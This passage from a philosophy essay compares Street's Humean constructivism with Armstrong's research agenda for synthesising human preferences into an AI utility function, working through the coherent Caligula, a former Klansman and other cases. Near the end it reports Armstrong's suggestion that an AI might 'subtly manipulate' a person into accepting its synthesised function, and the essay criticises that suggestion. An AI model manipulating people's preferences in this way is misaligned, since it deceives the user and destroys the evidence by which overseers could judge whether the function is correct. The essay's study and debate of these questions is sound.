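Another commenter argued that the penalty is justified even if the person has no preference for caution. Suppose a familiar world is worth 1 to the person and ten strange worlds are each worth 0, but the machine's estimate for each strange world is 5 too high or 5 too low, with equal probability. The machine will almost certainly overrate at least one strange world (with probability 1023/1024) and choose it over the familiar one. A penalty of more than 4 on each strange world would prevent this. A machine that kept track of its uncertainty about each world might not need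 a separate penalty. Armstrong said he would consider the argument, and four years later he said he believed he agreed.

This is a good argument when there is a correct value that the machine could get wrong. It applies to Wei Dai's case if there is a fact about which systems have experiences, and it applies whenever the machine only approximates the full synthesis. It doesn't apply to Irene's gap, because her attitudes don't fix any value for survival as a copy. Armstrong himself told AXRP that there is no true essence of human value to find.

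Irene may also judge that she has reason not to gamble when she can't tell what she would gain. Street could then count this caution as Irene's own and as a reason to refuse the copy. If she makes no such judgment and her other values don't support one, the penalty reflects only the designers' values. They may have good reasons by their own standards to build cautious machines, but on Street's view those reasons don't give Irene a reason to refuse.

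## Caligula: a consistent person with cruel values

In a 1999 essay on Korsgaard's lectures, the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who shares the Roman emperor's name and aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has his facts right and reasons without error, and nothing else he values counts against torture. His values are horrible, but they leave very little open, unlike Irene's, which didn't settle whether she should accept a copy of her mind.

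On Street's view, this Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people. If a new rack would hurt his prisoners more than the old one, he has a reason to buy it, just as Ann had a reason to buy a calculator. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* uses him to illustrate the familiar complaint that constructivism gives people too many reasons. Street could avoid this result only if cruelty were wrong regardless of what he values, or if every standpoint contained a value that ruled it out. She thinks neither is true, so she accepts that he has these reasons and tries to show that this isn't absurd.

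### Describing him in full

In her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street argues that accepting the reasons of such coherent eccentrics seems less strange once we have described them fully. The title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pains in the normal way, except for those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday.

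*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, describes two ways she fills in the case. In one, the man's indifference ends at midnight when Tuesday arrives, and he regrets having booked an agonising operation for that day. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are then effectively at war, since the earlier ones plot to make the Tuesday self suffer. In the other, he doesn't mind the pain even while it is happening, so it is unclear that he is in agony at all, and Tuesday looks like a sensible day for the operation. The reply favours a different reading from either of these, but Street's general point still holds, which is that some of the strangeness came from not having decided what the man was like.

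When we read a short description of Caligula, we tend to picture an ordinary man who also enjoys torture. Such a man would probably have friends, or want people to respect him, and some of these attachments might give him a reason to stop. To imagine the coherent Caligula, we have to remove all such attachments. He then seems less like a wicked man than like an intelligent predator from another planet, and it sounds less odd to say that such a creature has no reason to spare us.

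However, most people are disturbed by Caligula because of what happens to his victims, and a fuller description of his mind doesn't make that any better. Someone who thinks that agony gives everybody a reason to prevent it will think it gives the predator one too. Street has probably shown that the example is weaker evidence against her view than it first appears, but not that the intuition behind it is false.

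Street's defence works better for another of her eccentrics, a coherent anorexic who would rather starve to death than be heavy enough to live. Many real patients have a false picture of their bodies, and many care about friends, work or feeling well. On Street's view, these patients can have strong reasons to eat, whatever they say. The coherent anorexic sees her body accurately, knows that she will die and values nothing more than being thin. She harms mainly herself, and she resembles a hunger striker or an ascetic. Most people can understand giving up one's life for an ideal, even one they think worthless.

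The patient who values thinness is a more dangerous case in practice than the coherent Caligula. Nobody is likely to meet him, but a long illness might wear away a patient's other interests until thinness was almost all she valued. Her standpoint would then be coherent because she was ill. Street can't dismiss a value just because it has a bad origin, since she thinks natural selection shaped everyone's values without tracking any independent truth. Street could count the illness against the patient's value only if something else the patient still valued gave a reason to.

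### Does valuing anything commit him to more?

Kantian constructivists think that Caligula's standpoint, like every other, already contains a reason to stop. One argument for this, following the philosopher Alan Gewirth, starts from the rule about means that Street herself accepts. Whatever Caligula wants to do, he has to be alive and have some freedom to act, so he has a reason to protect his life and freedom. Anyone with any aim has the same reason to protect their own. On this argument, if being an agent is enough to justify Caligula's claim to life and freedom, it must also be enough to justify his prisoners' claims.

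Street objects that "an agent must value his humanity" can mean two things. It may be an independent truth about what agents ought to do, which a constructivist can't assume. Or it may only describe what counts as an agent, as "a parent must have children" does for parents, and then it gives nobody a reason. This objection seems too quick, because her own rule about means is supposed to follow from what judging is and still give people reasons. So the Kantian can probably keep the first step.

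But that step doesn't help the prisoners, since Caligula has to stay alive to torture them. The second step would help them, but it is much weaker. Caligula can agree that each prisoner has a reason to protect her own life without treating this as a reason for him. He thinks his own life matters because he needs it to torture people, not because he is an agent.

Julia Driver discusses a related argument by Michael Smith in her chapter of *Reading Parfit*, edited by Kirchin (2017). Smith's ideal agent can learn about the world and satisfy her desires. These abilities can conflict, so she also needs desires that prevent this, including a desire not to interfere with her own later use of them. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary for her not to extend the same desire to other people. Driver regards this extension as the tricky part. Caligula could answer that limiting the desire to himself isn't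 arbitrary, because his later self, unlike his prisoners, will carry on his projects.

### Reasons that come from living with others

Driver is a Humean too, but she thinks some reasons hold for all social beings, regardless of their individual differences, a view she calls substantive Humean constructivism. Social beings constantly judge one another's conduct, and David Hume observed that they couldn't converse on reasonable terms if each judged only from his own position. They therefore correct their judgments by taking up a general point of view, which lets a soldier admire the strength of an enemy city's walls even though he wants them destroyed. People who take up this point of view disapprove of killing for fun, and Driver concludes that even a perfectly coherent Caligula has no reason to harm anyone.

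These reasons depend on human nature, which could have been different, but Driver doesn't think that makes them arbitrary. For example, Chloe has a perfectly good reason to choose vanilla ice cream if she happens to like it. Driver concedes that rational beings with no social life might lack the reasons she describes, and so might extreme psychopaths. She compares her view with compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine our choices. She thinks both views give people less than they wanted but all they can reasonably expect.

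The concession about psychopaths is large because Gibbard's Caligula closely resembles an extreme psychopath. He may need the general point of view to talk to his guards or to predict what the Senate will tolerate, but he can use it as an anthropologist uses the rules of a foreign society, without taking its verdicts as reasons. Hume thought that people who fail in their duties to others can't bear to look at themselves, but Caligula can look at himself quite happily. If Driver insists that he still has no reason to torture, Street can ask what gives the general point of view authority over him.

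Driver's view is more convincing about people who already care what a fair observer would think. In her example, Samantha has no desire to give to Oxfam but sincerely recognises that she has a reason to. Street can also explain this case, as long as Samantha's recognition fits with her other judgments.

### The charge of relativism

Greif argues that Street's view is individual relativism and therefore not the new position she claims it is. Street does avoid one kind of relativism. For her, the truth of a claim about Caligula's reasons depends on Caligula's standpoint, not the speaker's, so if two prisoners disagree about what he has reason to do, at least one is wrong. Greif objects that reasons still vary from person to person, and that any reasons everyone shares are shared only by accident. He infers that, on her view, it makes no sense to ask whether torturing children for fun is wrong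 for everyone, and Caligula's conduct would be right.

The label seems fair, and Street admits most of what it implies. In a passage that Guardo quotes, she says that similarities in people's reasons depend on a shared human nature that is itself contingent. But the word "right" is misleading, because on Street's view Caligula makes no mistake by his own standards, but his prisoners don't have to approve of him. If they value their lives, they have reason to escape, and to kill him if that is the only way to survive. They can't truthfully tell him, though, that he has a reason to stop.

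*Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (Sommavilla de Souza Barros, 2019) defends Humean constructivism against the example with non-indexical contextualism, a theory about moral language. On this theory, "torture is wrong" expresses the same claim whoever says it, but whether the claim is true depends on the standards in the speaker's context. So when a prisoner asserts it and Caligula denies it, they contradict each other, though each may speak truly in his own context. The theory gives neither of them a reason to give up his view. Sommavilla suspects that people care more about having a definite answer than about having one that holds for everybody, but concedes that the evidence he discusses doesn't settle this.

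The charge also applies to beliefs, because Street thinks reasons for belief depend on a person's standpoint too. Greif points out that he might then have good reason to accept her theory while someone else had none. Street has claimed that her theory follows from every standpoint, which would prevent this, but Guardo argues that she can't hold both views. Her evolutionary argument assumes that people should choose between scientific hypotheses by their simplicity, clarity and explanatory power, so a thinker who didn't value these things needn't accept the argument.

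Guardo isn't very troubled by this, since real-life realists do value them. Street can't set Caligula aside this way, because she says a theory of value must hold up in hypothetical cases.

Realists offer a stronger truth about torture, one that holds in every possible world. Driver doubts that this is as reassuring as it sounds. She compares it to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, but there may be no single explanation of why. Similarly, if pain is necessarily bad, we can still ask what makes it bad.

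### An evil person's utility function

Armstrong accepts the same consequence as Street. If the person is evil, the synthesised utility function will be evil too. The procedure removes errors of fact, but this makes no difference in Caligula's case because he has none.

Caligula is in fact an easy subject for Armstrong's machine. Suppose he prefers each prisoner's suffering to her not suffering, with a weight of 10, and has no other preferences. The fit is exact:

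$$U_H = 10S,$$

where $S$ is the number of prisoners who suffer. He has no meta-preference against cruelty that could lower the weight. The difference between wanting something and judging it to be a reason, which mattered when Ann liked the thought of kicking dandelions, doesn't matter here either, since Caligula does both. Armstrong and Street agree about him more completely than they do about Nina or Irene.

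But because the function would be a powerful machine's goal, Armstrong considers several safeguards that have no counterpart in Street's theory.

### How a faithful synthesis could be a disaster

One safeguard is built into the synthesis, since most people's strong preference against everyone dying pushes the result away from that outcome. This protects the world from mistakes about a person's values only if that person has such a preference. Caligula might want everyone to stay alive, but only so that they could suffer for longer.

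Armstrong also wants to be able to judge the finished utility function, and he sees that this is puzzling. The function is by definition a synthesis of the person's true preferences, so it is hard to see how it could be a disaster. The only standard for judging it seems to be people's preferences, which the synthesis should already include.

He answers that some preferences lose their point if the machine turns them into small, weighted comparisons. A person may fear a siren world, which looks wonderful on inspection but is dreadful. She may also reassure herself that no hellworld could be so strange that nobody could explain what was wrong with it. Both thoughts are global meta-preferences because they are about the outcome as a whole.

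Armstrong gives another example, an argument that people lose little by having incoherent preferences. If the argument is sound, designers can worry less about fitting a person's preferences too closely, quirks included. But they would first have to decide whether it is sound, which is very hard to do inside the synthesis.

Armstrong suggests that the designers choose a few global meta-preferences as criteria and check the utility function against them, or have an AI do so during the synthesis. He also thinks a "last judge", who examines the result and can reject it, could be a sensible precaution, especially if the harm from a mistake would outweigh the benefit of perfection. The designers should use such checks sparingly, because a preference that the machine can handle in the normal way belongs in the synthesis.

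This explains how a utility function can fail the person it was made for, but not what is wrong with Caligula's. He could inspect his function for siren worlds and hellworlds, find that it gave him exactly what he wanted, and approve it, so it is a disaster only by other people's standards.

Armstrong allows for those standards by distinguishing the designers' global meta-preferences from the subject's. The designers can let the subject's global preferences change the procedure or override them with their own judgment, provided they recognise that they are doing so. He thinks some overriding may be inevitable because most people haven't thought deeply about how to combine their preferences, but that reason wouldn't apply to a Caligula who had.

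### Removing cruelty before adding people together

A further safeguard applies when an AI serves many people. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers adding up their separate utility functions and worries that a majority could have too much power. Suppose 1,000 spectators would each gain 1 from watching someone torture a prisoner, and it would cost her 500. The total is

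$$1000 - 500 = 500,$$

so an AI that maximised the sum would arrange the torture.

Removing every preference about other people would prevent this, but it would also remove the wish that others should have basic human rights, along with most preferences about how society should work. Armstrong instead proposes removing only anti-altruistic preferences, meaning preferences for other people's suffering. The spectators' 1,000 points then disappear, and torture scores $-500$. He would still allow punishment that deters crime or gives a victim retribution, but not punishment for the sake of abstract justice.

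The exception for retribution is hard to reconcile with the rule, because a victim who wants her attacker to suffer has a preference for someone's suffering. Armstrong also finds it difficult to separate wanting a higher status from wanting others to have a lower one. Caligula could try to exploit this difficulty by saying he only wants to be the most feared man in Rome. The rule also doesn't affect indifference. If an emperor wants a palace and doesn't care how many slaves die building it, his preference still counts in full, and only the slaves' own preferences count against it.

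Armstrong suggests that people might agree to such a rule in a moral parliament, an imagined negotiation between different people's values. People often care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's, so a majority might give up their cruel preferences. Caligula would presumably vote against the rule, and Armstrong wouldn't have to show that Caligula was mistaken. The outcome resembles the verdict from Driver's general point of view, but it requires no claim about what Caligula has reason to do. However, the rule applies only when the AI combines several people's utility functions, so an AI that served Caligula alone would still maximise $10S$.

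### Checks from the designers' standpoint

A constructivist can easily allow the designers to refuse to build such an AI. If they judge that they have conclusive reason to protect other people, and a veto is the only way to protect them, Street's rule about means gives the designers a reason to use it. Caligula doesn't have to agree, and Street's view doesn't oblige anyone to help him do what he has reason to do.

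But the designers couldn't then claim that the edited function represents Caligula's values. If they remove his preference for suffering, every outcome scores 0, and whatever the AI does next will come from the designers. If an ordinary person had one cruel preference among thousands, the edited function would still represent most of her values.

It would be more accurate to leave $U_H$ unedited and record separately what the designers forbid the AI to do. This would also help them interpret a failed check. If a utility function favours torture, the synthesis may have misrepresented a kind person or accurately represented a cruel one. The designers should repair the synthesis only if it misrepresented the person, since otherwise the change would make the function less faithful. They can't tell which happened from the function alone, so they would have to check the preferences that went into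 it.

Street's view would also justify the checks of a designer with very different values. If Caligula built the machine, his standpoint would give him a reason to remove his subjects' kindness before adding up their preferences. A Kantian could call this a mistake if the argument from agency succeeded, and Driver could criticise it from the general point of view. Street could say she and the subjects have reasons to stop him, but she couldn't say he was wrong by his own standards.

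## A former Klan member: values that change, and results a person rejects

Greif describes a former Ku Klux Klan member whose values, unlike the coherent Caligula's, have changed. The man now deeply regrets joining the Klan and what he did as a member, though he hasn't learned any new facts about the people he hated.

Greif argues that, on Street's view, this regret may be mistaken. A man who regrets joining the Klan thinks he had conclusive reason not to join, but Street holds that his reasons at the time depended on his standpoint at the time. Suppose he was a racist at heart, his racism didn't rest on false beliefs, and none of his other values counted decisively against joining. Then he had no conclusive reason to stay out, and he is wrong to think he did.

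The same argument applies to the future. If a woman will one day have very different values, Greif thinks she can't correctly judge that future self by her present values, and so can't legitimately set long-term goals for who she wants to be. He calls this evaluative shortsightedness.

Greif based the objection on an earlier one by Jaeger, whose *The Wisdom of Hindsight and the Limits of Humean Constructivism* (2015) discusses reasons that people discover only because their values have changed. Jaeger treats what a woman called Lynn later thinks and says about her past reasons as evidence that she had them all along. He says it would be evidence even if she had since become a different person.

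Jaeger compares Street with the quasi-realists Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, who explain moral claims by people's attitudes but want to keep ordinary talk of moral truth. They can say it is true that Lynn had a reason, because in their sense of "true" this adds nothing to saying that she had one, and they needn't decide whether the reason really existed. Street has criticised them for leaving this open, arguing that their naturalism should lead them to deny that it did. Jaeger argues that Street would face a worse version of the problem if she tried to allow for reasons discovered in hindsight. If she leaves them out, he thinks she ignores reasons central to moral development.

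### What the man can truthfully regret

Street can reply that the man's old standpoint may have included values he hadn't noticed. If he already cared about kindness and equality but suppressed these values, he may have had conclusive reason to stay out of the Klan. Greif accepts this. Many real conversions probably happen this way, since something has to move a person to change, and it is often a value he already had. But this reply doesn't apply to a man who had no such values.

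Greif suggests that constructivists could also reply that the man's regret is really about the present and shows other people that he now opposes racism. They would then have to explain why the regret seems to be about the past. A man who lies awake thinking about one particular family he frightened would be hard to convince.

A better reply is that regretting is something the man does now, so his present standpoint determines whether he has reason to do it. By his present values, having frightened the family gives him reason to regret what he did, apologise and make amends. He can have these reasons even if he had no reason to stay at home that night. Similarly, Caligula's prisoners have reasons to stop him although he has no reason to stop.

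If this reply is right, the man can't truthfully say that he had a reason to refuse when the Klan recruited him, though many people in his position would want to say so.

The reply works better for the future. Someone who values kindness can have a reason to turn down a job that would make her callous, even if she wouldn't mind being callous once she had changed. Her present values are enough to support a goal about who she becomes, so Greif exaggerates when he says that Street's view limits people to a period close to the present.

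Not every change in standards calls for regret. *Not a Good Fix* (Klenk and van de Poel 2023) gives the example of the Junkers G.38, a luxurious 1930s airliner. Modern passengers wouldn't put up with its noise, but it was an excellent aircraft then, and nobody needs to regret having admired it. Street can explain the difference by what people care about now. The former Klansman cares about what happened to his victims, whenever it happened, whereas few people today mind that passengers once travelled in a noisy plane.

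### Breaking with a value or giving it up

Greif raises a related question about Alex, the smoker with plans for his seventies. Suppose these plans give him decisive reason to stop smoking, and he knows this, but he says "To hell with it!" and decides to go on smoking indefinitely. He may be making a mistake by his own standards, or he may have changed his values, in which case he isn't making a mistake.

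Street accepts that people can stop valuing anything at all, so they can presumably also give up a single value or come to care less about it. Since she doesn't explain how to tell when this has happened, Greif relies on what Alex says and does, and both suggest that Alex's values changed. He thinks we could redescribe any supposed case of underestimating a value as a change in what the person values. If so, Street can't claim that people underestimate their values, although they could still be wrong about their reasons because they had the facts wrong.

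If Alex still saves money for the boat he wants to build in his seventies, that is evidence that he still cares about it. Even if he has sincerely changed his mind about how much a cigarette is worth, the new judgment fails Street's test as long as he still thinks he has strong reasons to build the boat. To avoid the mistake, he would also have to stop caring about the boat and everything else that depends on his health. Some people who say "To hell with it!" may mean all that, but most probably don't.

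A machine that learns from people's choices has the same difficulty. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to these about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

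Some participants considered fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. An AI should follow the change in the first case and perhaps ignore it in the second, but the choices could look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

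The study covered only days, and laypeople made the choices, but instability already made prediction harder. One type of model, trained on each person's own answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. Its errors for the least stable group also generally increased as more questions came between training and prediction.

Asking for reasons would fit Street's theory, since it starts from what people take to be reasons. But it wouldn't settle every case. Alex has already explained himself, and Greif finds the explanation itself ambiguous.

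### When a mistake changes what is right

Greif also argues that, on Street's view, a person's mistakes can change what is right for her. In his example, someone makes five judgments, $J_1$ to $J_5$. The first three withstand scrutiny, and two more that she hasn't noticed, $J_6$ and $J_7$, follow from her standpoint. She then reasons badly and drops $J_1$ as incorrect. Later she makes another mistake, drops $J_2$ and adopts $J_8$. The correct judgments for her are now $J_4$, $J_5$, $J_8$ and $J_9$, none of which was correct for her before. Greif thinks it is hard to take morality seriously if what is right can depend on errors like these.

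The example has a flaw, because Greif's list of what follows should include $J_1$ but doesn't. On Greif's own reading of Street, $J_1$ withstands scrutiny if the person's other judgments, $J_2$ to $J_5$, entail it together with the facts. When the person drops $J_1$, her standpoint consists of exactly those four judgments. They still entail $J_1$, so it is still correct for her even though she no longer accepts it.

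The objection is stronger if a judgment only has to be compatible with the person's other judgments. Suppose Rosa loves painting for its own sake but wrongly concludes that it conflicts with her duty to her parents. She stops painting, and after ten years she no longer cares about it. Her love of painting was compatible with everything else she valued, but nothing else she valued entailed it. So she no longer has a reason to paint, and she lost it because of her mistake about her duty.

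Mistakes can change people's reasons under other theories too. Most realists would agree that someone who foolishly promises to help a friend move house on Sunday now has a reason to help. But a realist can add that painting is still worthwhile and that Rosa no longer sees that. Street can say only that Rosa made a mistake by the standards she had at the time. If Rosa still cares about not being misled by bad arguments, discovering the mistake might give her a reason to try painting again.

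### A fixed function for a changing person

Armstrong's procedure also starts from a person at a particular time. A function built for the Klansman while he was a member would have reflected his bigotry, just as Caligula's reflected his cruelty. One built today would reverse many of the earlier one's rankings.

Partial-preference synthesis can easily represent the man's regret. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the procedure ends in a utility function over whole histories of the world. The function it produces for him today can rank a history in which he never joined the Klan above the actual one, without implying that he had a reason not to join at the time.

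On Street's view, the man's reasons change when his standpoint does. But an AI that kept maximising his old function for years would go on promoting segregation after he had turned against it. It might even keep him away from people who could change his mind, unless he already had a strong preference against such interference.

Armstrong wants a lasting utility function partly because an AI may modify itself. An agent with a utility function usually has a reason to keep it, since a version with different goals would probably score worse on the current function. Other kinds of preferences seem less stable to him. Since he expects human preferences to become fixed in the near future anyway, he would rather start from a stable form. He also thinks utility functions are easier to move between agents or situations. But the stability that protects a good function from accidental change would also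 protect a function built from the Klansman's values.

A commenter on the agenda agreed that AI safety needs some formal way to combine preferences but doubted that the result should be a utility function. His example was a robot that people want to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it. This preference is about how the robot makes decisions. To turn it into a utility function over states of the world, the designers would have to identify the decision process in each state, score it and convert the score into utility. Each step could introduce errors, and a powerful robot might exploit connections that the designers hadn't noticed. He allowed that defining utility over states of the world might still be necessary for stability, because it ties the robot's goals to the world outside it.

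Another researcher questioned whether designers need to define human preferences explicitly before building a superintelligent AI. If they could make an AI that was really trying to help a person, it might work out her preferences as it went along. Armstrong replied that "what humans want" has no definite meaning without further assumptions. To help the former Klansman, for example, the AI would need an assumption about whether to serve his current values or the ones he held in the Klan.

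### Averages and updates

Armstrong suggests that the machine could average a person's utility functions over a period, since people's preferences vary from day to day without making them feel like different people. A short period gives momentary urges too much influence, but lengthening it leaves more room for drift or manipulation.

Averaging suits moods better than conversions. Suppose segregation had a value of 5 for the man throughout ten years in the Klan and has had a value of $-7$ in the two years since. The average over the whole period is

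$$\frac{10 \times 5 + 2 \times (-7)}{12} = 3,$$

so the AI would still favour segregation. (The values are invented.) The man would be appalled, and no version of him ever held the view that the average represents.

The designers could instead rebuild the function whenever he changed. It would then track him more closely, but it would also track changes that the AI had caused. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two ways in which alignment methods ignore change. Some target a fixed set of values, while personalised assistants target whatever preferences they currently infer. The second approach can be updated, but it still includes no standard for which changes an assistant should welcome.

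To fill this gap, Kanwal and Tran would require changes in values to be well informed, as well as coherent and endorsed on reflection. But endorsement depends on who reflects. The former Klansman endorses his conversion now but wouldn't have beforehand, and a new Klan recruit may endorse his own change just as firmly. Coherence doesn't distinguish the two changes either, and in Greif's case the conversion didn't depend on better information.

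### Room for moral growth

Armstrong recognises that many people regard moral growth as part of who they are, and that a stable utility function may leave little room for it. He thinks some kinds of growth are easy to include. People can become more skilled and knowledgeable without changing their basic values. Learning facts can also look like moral learning. For example, someone might want to be an anarchist only if anarchism turns out to make people flourish most. People may also take on new commitments through jobs and alliances, as when someone accepts work promoting the Anarchist party.

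Society could improve without anyone's values changing if an AI gave everyone's preferences roughly equal weight. In a segregated town, the AI would count the victims' preferences as well as the Klansman's. That might matter more to the victims than his conversion would, but he wouldn't have grown morally.

His actual conversion is harder to include because it didn't come from learning facts. Armstrong considers a slider that gradually makes people's values less selfish, but this feels like a cheat to him. If the designers already know where a person's values will end up, the gradual change only delays that result. They could instead let her values change freely within certain limits. The limits would have to prevent random drift, and changing goals would make it harder to achieve any of them efficiently. She would therefore need a preference for continued moral learning itself, strong enough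 that she would give up some efficiency for it. Armstrong thinks the synthesis would have to allow for this preference from the start, and he leaves the details to further research.

Street's theory needs no special rule for growth, because a person's reasons change with her standpoint. The theory therefore treats the Klansman's conversion and a kind man's descent into racism alike. Each man can call his change an improvement by his new standards. If growth means getting closer to values that are correct for everyone, the theory implies that no such growth is possible.

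### When the person says no

Suppose an AI synthesizes a woman's values and tells her "this is what you really prefer", and she answers "no". Armstrong thinks almost everyone would answer this way. Her answer is informative if she can say what the synthesis got wrong, for example that it gave too little weight to her music. But people also tend to reject values just because someone has imposed them.

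Armstrong compares this tendency to a preference for rejecting any $U_H$ that a synthesis produces. The AI can't satisfy it by revising $U_H$, because the preference applies to the revised version too. He thinks nearly everyone has this preference weakly, and that people's other preferences should stop the AI from forcibly rewriting people so that they want $U_H$.

The woman may also like the outcome but dislike how it came about. Armstrong uses the term "gratifications" for preferences about how people achieve things, such as a player's wish to win a game by a clever move. Because the machine constructs the function rather than discovering it, he sees some freedom to let her take part. The AI could build a first version and improve it with her help, which might make her more willing to accept the result.

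Taking part could also change what she prefers. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their earlier preferences were weak. If the woman chooses between two versions of her function, she may become attached to the one she picks. Her later approval would then be weaker evidence that the function represented her well at the start.

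Armstrong goes further and suggests that, if the designers were confident that the function was fairly safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" her preferences towards it. When a reader asked why, he said that people have inconsistent preferences and would probably insist that their true preferences differed slightly from whatever the AI had found. The reader replied that the AI could then let people change the function, and they might learn over time that being capricious didn't serve them well. The reader added that people who discovered the manipulation might trust the AI less and rebel more.

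The reader's objection is strong. Another objection is that if the AI can make the woman accept its function, her acceptance is no longer evidence that the function is good. Armstrong allows steering only towards a function that designers already trust, but if they were wrong to trust it, steering would have removed one of the best ways to find out. Steering is also hard to reconcile with his one-step hypotheticals, which he kept short so that the questioner couldn't shape the answers.

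Influencing people's preferences isn't always wrong. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately encourage tolerance and that public-health programmes try to change attitudes to smoking. But a smoker can recognise that a poster is trying to persuade them and disagree with it, whereas subtle manipulation works partly because the person doesn't notice it.

### What would justify overruling a refusal?

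On Street's view, a person can be wrong to reject a result. Suppose an AI tells Alex that by his own standards he should stop smoking, and he refuses to listen. If he refuses only because he falsely believes that an insurance company controls the AI, his judgment that he has reason to ignore the advice does not withstand scrutiny. But he may also refuse because he values making his own decisions. His judgment that he has reason to ignore the advice could then withstand scrutiny even if he is wrong about smoking. In that case, he would have conclusive reason to stop and also a reason not to let the AI make him stop.

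So showing that Alex is mistaken isn't enough to justify overruling him. His own values might justify it if, for example, he had asked a friend to hide his cigarettes whenever he weakened. His present standpoint probably still supports that request if he is only tempted, but it may not if his values have changed, so the friend would need to know which has happened. Other people's values can also give them reasons to intervene. The Klansman's neighbours had reason to stop him whether or not he agreed, but they would have been protecting themselves, and they didn't need to claim that they were carrying out his real wishes.

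The case for accepting a result from Armstrong's machine is weaker when the machine has filled a gap with a default, as it did when it counted the copy of Irene's mind as four tenths of her. If Irene rejects that figure, nothing in her values makes it more accurate than her refusal.
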